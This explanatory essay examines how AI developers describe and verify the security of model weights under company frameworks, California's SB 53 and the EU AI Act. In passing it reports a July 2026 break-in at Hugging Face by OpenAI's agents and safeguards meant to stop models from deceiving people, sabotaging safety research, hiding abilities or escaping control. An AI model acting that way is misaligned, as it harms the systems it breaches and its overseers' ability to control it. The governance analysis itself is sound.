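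Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some biology tests and about the same on a demanding virology test, yet it did not reach the CBRN alert that Deep Think had set off. Google had meanwhile changed its method to focus on expected real-world harm. It also had evidence that the model mostly saved people time and lacked the detail a weapon-maker would need. The new finding may well be correct, but outsiders cannot tell how much it rests on that evidence and how much on the change in method.

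### The models of 2026

*Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, reports that the model also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and that mitigations remained active. "Mitigations" could mean safeguards against misuse, protection of the weights, or both.

In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed version 3.1 as the latest framework and Gemini 3 Pro as the only model under safety reports. The company described the model cards as summaries of its results.

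Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, got a much longer report. According to thezvi's newsletter commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*, the safety report runs to 217 pages, and in the shorter model card Google "cannot rule out various thresholds". The recommended security level depends on which thresholds these are. If they include a CCL for misuse, it is SL2+. Google also has tracked capability levels, lower thresholds introduced in April for significant but less severe risks. For these it recommends no particular security level and requires only security it considers adequate.

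SL3 and SL4 probably don't apply. In its headings, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that humans remain involved where parts of the work are becoming automated. The chapter on mitigations has headings for training, safeguards during use, monitoring, control of the AI and access for trusted users. None is specifically about weight theft, but Google could have stated a security level under any of them, so the headings don't show that it made no claim.

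Theft would matter more for this model than for its predecessors. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon "without cyber guardrails". He said it could find and fix critical software flaws by itself. Anyone who stole such a version would have fewer restrictions to remove. The newspaper listed four areas where Google wanted stronger safeguards before wider release: misuse, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), monitoring for misalignment, and sandboxes. Better sandboxes might help protect the weights from the model itself, but they would do little to stop a dishonest employee from stealing them.

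| Model | Reported finding | Level the framework recommends | Google's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN level not ruled out; later judged below it | SL2 if it had reached the level | Aligned with SL2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No CCL reached; cyber alert reached | None at that point | General controls, no RAND level |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No cyber CCL reached; cyber alert reached | None for cyber at that point | Not established |
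| Gemini 4 Argon | Several thresholds not ruled out | SL2+ if they include a CCL for misuse | Not established |

### Criticism of the evidence

Critics have mostly questioned how much Google publishes about its models and have paid little attention to weight security. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. Google's spokesperson did not say whether the UK or US government AI safety institutes had tested the model.

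When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager", according to Fortune. The spokesperson answered that Google would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology feared that Google might then stop releasing separate test results for specialised versions of a model. Google partly addressed this concern when it tested Deep Think, a later version in the same family, in full and published the results in that version's card. The card did not give comparable detail about security.

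thezvi welcomed the length of the Argon report but found it frustrating, because many scores lacked the context needed to interpret them and some comparisons seemed chosen to make Argon look better. These objections concern safety tests, but they are relevant to security because the test results determine which security level the framework recommends.

Nobody appears to have publicly challenged Google's SL2 sentence the way Greenblatt and Habryka challenged Anthropic. This does not mean that Google's claim was sounder, because it gave critics only one sentence to examine, while Anthropic's critics worked from the list of attackers, footnote and change log it had published. A company that describes its security in detail can expect more criticism than one that doesn't, which creates an unfortunate incentive to disclose less.

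### Strong security that Google does not describe

Google may have good security and see no need to describe it in tiers. It has long experience of protecting other people's data, and it trains Gemini on chips it designed itself. Unlike Anthropic, it does not have to keep its most valuable model in a competitor's data centre. Google DeepMind writes that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels. Even Habryka, when he criticised Anthropic's cloud arrangements, thought Google's data centres were more secure than Microsoft's.

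This argument is reasonable, and Google might well do better than a younger company with a more detailed policy. But a large company also has many employees and connected systems, and its experience with customer data does not show how many researchers can copy a model's weights. Staff who develop a model often need kinds of access that running a service for customers does not require.

Outsiders can verify only part of Google's security. They can read its general security documentation, look for flaws through its reward programme and watch for reported break-ins. They cannot learn from this who can access Gemini's weights, whether one person can copy them or how quickly Google would notice. Google has not published the penetration test results that might help. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it makes no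 similar promise to tell the public which security level is in place.

Google could state a security level for each new model without revealing its defences, as it did for Deep Think, so secrecy doesn't fully explain what it leaves out. It could also say whether SL2+ is already in place across its frontier models, which it doesn't do in version 3.1. An outside reviewer could then check the claim against the systems. Without a stated level, a reviewer could judge how strong Google's security is but not whether Google had kept its word.

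### xAI's broader claim

xAI, which develops the Grok models, claimed more than Google in fewer words. In its Risk Management Framework, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates to 20 August 2025, the company stated that its security would withstand a motivated non-state actor. Taken literally, this covers criminal syndicates, the elite non-state groups that Anthropic excluded, and an xAI engineer who wants to sell the weights.

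The safety evidence xAI published alongside it concerns model behaviour rather than security. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on the same day, says the company evaluates how its models behave and adds safeguards to reduce risks, mainly malicious use and loss of control. Tests of a model's behaviour cannot show whether a criminal could copy its weights from a server.

The breadth of xAI's claim is a reason to doubt it. Anthropic described its controls at length but never promised to stop every non-state attacker, and in February 2026 it wrote that it had not achieved protection against insiders with access. xAI may have solved this problem, but readers would need an outside audit, or at least a description of how xAI controls its staff's access, before they could believe that.

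It is also unclear whether the claim still stands. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) cited a differently named policy, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The assessments the card introduces cover weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as well as malicious use and loss of control. The new name alone doesn't show whether xAI kept, narrowed or dropped its promise about non-state attackers.

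## Laws and outside reviewers that can check a claim

Until 2026 a developer that fell short of its own security policy risked little more than its reputation. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand evidence from them. Both California and the Commission can now ask whether a company's account of its security is true, though neither awards security tiers.

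### What SB 53 makes binding

California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Because this definition includes storage, a company with easily stolen weights can create such a risk without releasing anything.

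The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from tampering and theft, whether by outsiders or by its own people. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could probably comply even if it openly declared engineers with access out of scope.

The law doesn't define "unreleased". The word could cover any weights that nobody can download, including those of a model that customers use through the developer's servers. It could also cover only the weights of models that haven't launched yet, in which case Claude Opus 4 would have lost this protection on its launch day. The first, wider reading seems better because the legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to others and used a different word here.

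A developer that breaks its published framework violates the law, so specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. For example, a company that promises two-person approval for every access to the weights breaks the law if it lets one engineer work without it. It is much harder to catch a company breaking a promise to take "appropriate measures". A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's insider exclusion of May 2025 would have met that condition, since the company published its reasons in the changelog.

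The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), contrasting it with New York's RAISE Act, which the group described as requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. Under such a rule, a regulator could object to weak security even if the company had described it accurately.

It isn't always clear which document the law makes binding. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it addresses requirements such as those of SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". A promise that appears only in the policy may therefore fall outside the framework that the law requires Anthropic to follow.

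The rule on false statements is harder to avoid. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If Anthropic declared its weights "highly protected" today and turned out to be wrong, it would have a defence if its officers had examined the evidence and honestly reached that view. Officers who had never asked about open exceptions would have a weaker one. (The declaration of May 2025 came before the law took effect.)

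The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

They also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a gang copied an entire model and kept it for later use, this rule would not require the developer to tell the state. The disclosure rules also did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or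 evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

Employees may be the most useful source of evidence. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General that their employer has violated the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. A security engineer who knows that a published description of the controls is false could report it this way. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, although contractors may know about weaknesses that the company's own staff never see.

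Developers may redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. An investigator who later doubted a claim would therefore have the full text to check it against.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

The first public dispute over a developer's duty to follow its own framework began in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions by the model itself, rather than the theft of weights.

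OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It wrote in the model's system card that this meant "activating the associated safeguards". Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, these include misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of the model, which are meant to keep it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment.

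OpenAI's customer guide, *Cyber Safety*, describes the additional safeguards as training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitoring for suspicious activity, and sending high-risk traffic to a less capable model. All of these address misuse by customers. OpenAI may also have had safeguards against misalignment and left them out of the guide because customers would have little need to read about them.

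OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". It said the misalignment safeguards were necessary only if a model had a High cyber rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had given this explanation in the system card it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

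The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule. According to the framework, a model with strong cyber skills could escape the company's control if it can also act alone for long periods. The reading fits the requirement itself less well, because a High cyber rating appears to trigger the misalignment safeguards without a further condition. OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cyber skills. It treated the model as High in cyber skills because it lacked definitive evidence either way, but accepted indirect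 tests of autonomy as sufficient reason not to apply the misalignment safeguards.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. There appears to have been no public ruling on the complaint since. California sued OpenAI later in the year over what the Attorney General called a loss of control, but it is unclear whether the complaint contributed to that lawsuit.

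The complaint still matters for weight security, because the same High rating triggers OpenAI's security controls. If a company can narrow one of a tier's requirements in a launch-day document, it could narrow the security requirement the same way. Readers would then have to check the system card for new conditions to know what the tier requires. Anthropic at least amended its policy before it relied on the narrower insider rule. A ruling could have settled whether a developer can legally rely on its own interpretation or must follow the ordinary meaning of what it published.

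### The EU's security goal and its treatment of insiders

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code.

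Under the Code, a developer defines a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its measures should withstand, and bases its measures on that goal. The goal must cover both insiders and non-state outsiders. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection of unreleased model parameters and protection against insider threats among the measures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also counts insider risks among the Code's requirements.

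This is broader than ASL-3 after 14 May 2025, when Anthropic excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. A Security Goal with the same exclusion would leave out the insiders best able to steal a model, and it's hard to see how that would satisfy the Code. But the Code doesn't specify how many attempts by insiders a company must be able to stop. Anthropic could comply by doing more for the EU than it promises in its RSP, but the two documents would describe different levels of protection for the same weights.

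The Act's duties for model developers began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. These included Claude Opus 4, the model behind the first ASL-3 claim, which Anthropic had launched ten weeks earlier. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so a false answer to the Commission could cost it far more than one in California.

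### The Commission's requests of August 2026

The Commission used these powers within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

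Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered how developers protect their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks", use outside evaluators and monitor models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. However, Arab48 described the replies from more than 30 companies as being about safety and security, so it is unclear how many had to explain how they protect their weights.

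In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures about the summer's agent incidents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to those incidents.

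No finding against either company appears to have followed by early December, and Arab48 stressed that a request does not itself imply a violation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. A Commission spokesman said in September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would take a dangerous model away from customers, but the weights would still be on the developer's servers and could be stolen, so an order to fix the controls would be more useful for weight security.

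The AI Office's requests could still accomplish more than any critic of ASL-3 did, because the Office can fine a company for a misleading answer. Greenblatt and Habryka could only ask Anthropic questions in public, and Anthropic was free to ignore them. However, the public may never see the answers the Office receives, so the Commission would have to publish at least its conclusions to help outsiders judge a claim.

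### Reviews that Anthropic commissions

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to commissioning a third-party review about once a year, and the commitment remains in version 3.4. The review checks whether the company followed its main procedures and focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For ASL-3, a reviewer could confirm that staff wrote a Safeguards Report, that the two responsible officers approved it and that the board received it, even if the approved controls were weak.

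A procedural review might still answer Greenblatt's question of whether Anthropic was in compliance before it changed the insider rule, since that depends largely on dates. Anthropic does not promise in either version to publish the results, and no such review has come up in the public arguments about ASL-3.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has also planned for outside experts to review its Risk Reports. A review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organisations do this kind of work.

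Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers are fairly strong. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. At least one reviewer sees each section of the report, with redactions only for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may criticise the company but must not disclose confidential information.

Reviewers could read the text on two-person approval that Anthropic removed from its February report, but reading a description of a control doesn't show whether it works. Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but doesn't require experience breaking into networks, so a reviewer who is very good at noticing that a model is hiding its skills could still miss a poorly configured server.

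### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite two common security certifications. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing information security risks. Both involve outside checks that a company may have trouble passing if it keeps poor records or never removes former employees' accounts.

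These audits do not test whether a crime syndicate could steal a particular model. The company largely decides which systems and controls the auditor examines, so the audit could cover the service that customers use and leave out a research cluster that holds the same weights. Auditors also usually check samples of records. They might confirm that managers reviewed a list of privileged accounts every quarter without checking whether one of those accounts could copy the weights unnoticed.

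A SOC 2 report is not evidence that Anthropic has moved up to ASL-3. Version 2.2 of the company's policy named SOC 2 compliance as an example of outside validation under ASL-2, the lower standard that already applied to all its models.

### Newer plans for audits

An Illinois law requires AI developers to undergo audits from 2028. The Next Web reported that OpenAI backed the law, which has stronger requirements than SB 53. If auditors measure a developer against its own framework, they will check the security of its model weights only where the framework makes promises they can test. California's registry of AI auditors may make auditors easier to find, but registration alone doesn't give them access to a company's systems.

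In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so whether the audit covers the model weights probably depends on what each company asks the auditor to examine. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could learn a lot about who can access the weights, but the reported subjects of OpenAI's later agreements did not include theft.

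### What an audit of the ASL-3 claim would need

If Anthropic now asked an independent auditor to decide whether its claim of 22 May 2025 was true, the auditor would first have to settle what the claim meant. "Highly protected" and "most attackers" have no agreed measure, and Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about which people at cloud companies were in scope. The auditor would need to publish its interpretation before seeing the evidence, so that neither side could adjust it to suit the result.

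| Evidence | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | Every account belongs to someone on an approved list, and the logs show a second person's approval for each access | Unknown accounts, or access without approval |
| Open exceptions | None gives an attacker in scope a route to the weights | One exception, or several together, opens such a route |
| Partner controls | Tests on the partner's own machines confirm the required controls | Anthropic has only the partner's written assurance |
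| Red-team results | Skilled teams fail, and security staff notice them in time | A team with a criminal group's resources gets the weights out |

An auditor should count at least three groups separately: staff with standing access, staff who could request access, and partners' employees who could physically reach the machines. Anthropic excluded the first two groups in version 2.2, so a theft by someone in either group would not disprove the claim. The auditor should still report the size of those two groups, which Greenblatt found was missing.

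The auditor would need the list of exceptions as it stood on 22 May, with the location and age of each, because the total alone is of little use. The auditor should also look for combinations of exceptions, such as a laptop that can run unapproved programs and belongs to someone whose access doesn't require the second approval.

An auditor needs to make site visits as well as review documents to check a cloud partner's controls. The auditor could ask the cloud company to show who can enter the data center, who can change the software the model runs on, and whether either group could reach decrypted weights. If the company refused, the auditor should limit its conclusions to Anthropic's own systems.

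The most direct evidence comes from red teams, hired attackers who try to steal the weights, but a few failed attempts are weaker evidence of security than they seem. If an attack succeeds 26% of the time, ten independent attempts will all fail about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten straight failures therefore can't rule out a success rate of about one in four at the usual 95% confidence level. After thirty straight failures, the upper limit on the success rate falls to just under 10%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and hired teams stop when the contract ends, so the auditor should also ask how far each team got and how quickly staff noticed.

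Most of this evidence would have to date from May 2025. Tests of today's systems can't show how well Anthropic protected the weights then, so the auditor would depend on old logs, configurations and test reports. If Anthropic had not kept them, the auditor might have to conclude that nobody can now confirm or reject the claim.

The auditor could publish a verdict for each type of attacker without describing the defences. In a hypothetical verdict, the auditor might state that Anthropic met the standard against criminal groups on its own servers, that the evidence was insufficient for one cloud partner, and that the promise did not cover between 50 and 200 people. The auditor could add that it had found three serious exceptions, all of which Anthropic had since closed. A thief could not learn from this where the weights were, how fast data could leave or which alarms were active.

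Anthropic's rules for reviewing Risk Reports offer a way to handle the rest. Anthropic asks reviewers to judge whether its redactions are justified and whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement, without revealing that material. An auditor of ASL-3 could do the same and give the full findings to the board and, where the law allows, to a regulator. If a serious weakness had not yet been fixed, the auditor could delay that part of the report until a set date. Anthropic would then have time to fix the weakness but could not postpone publication indefinitely.
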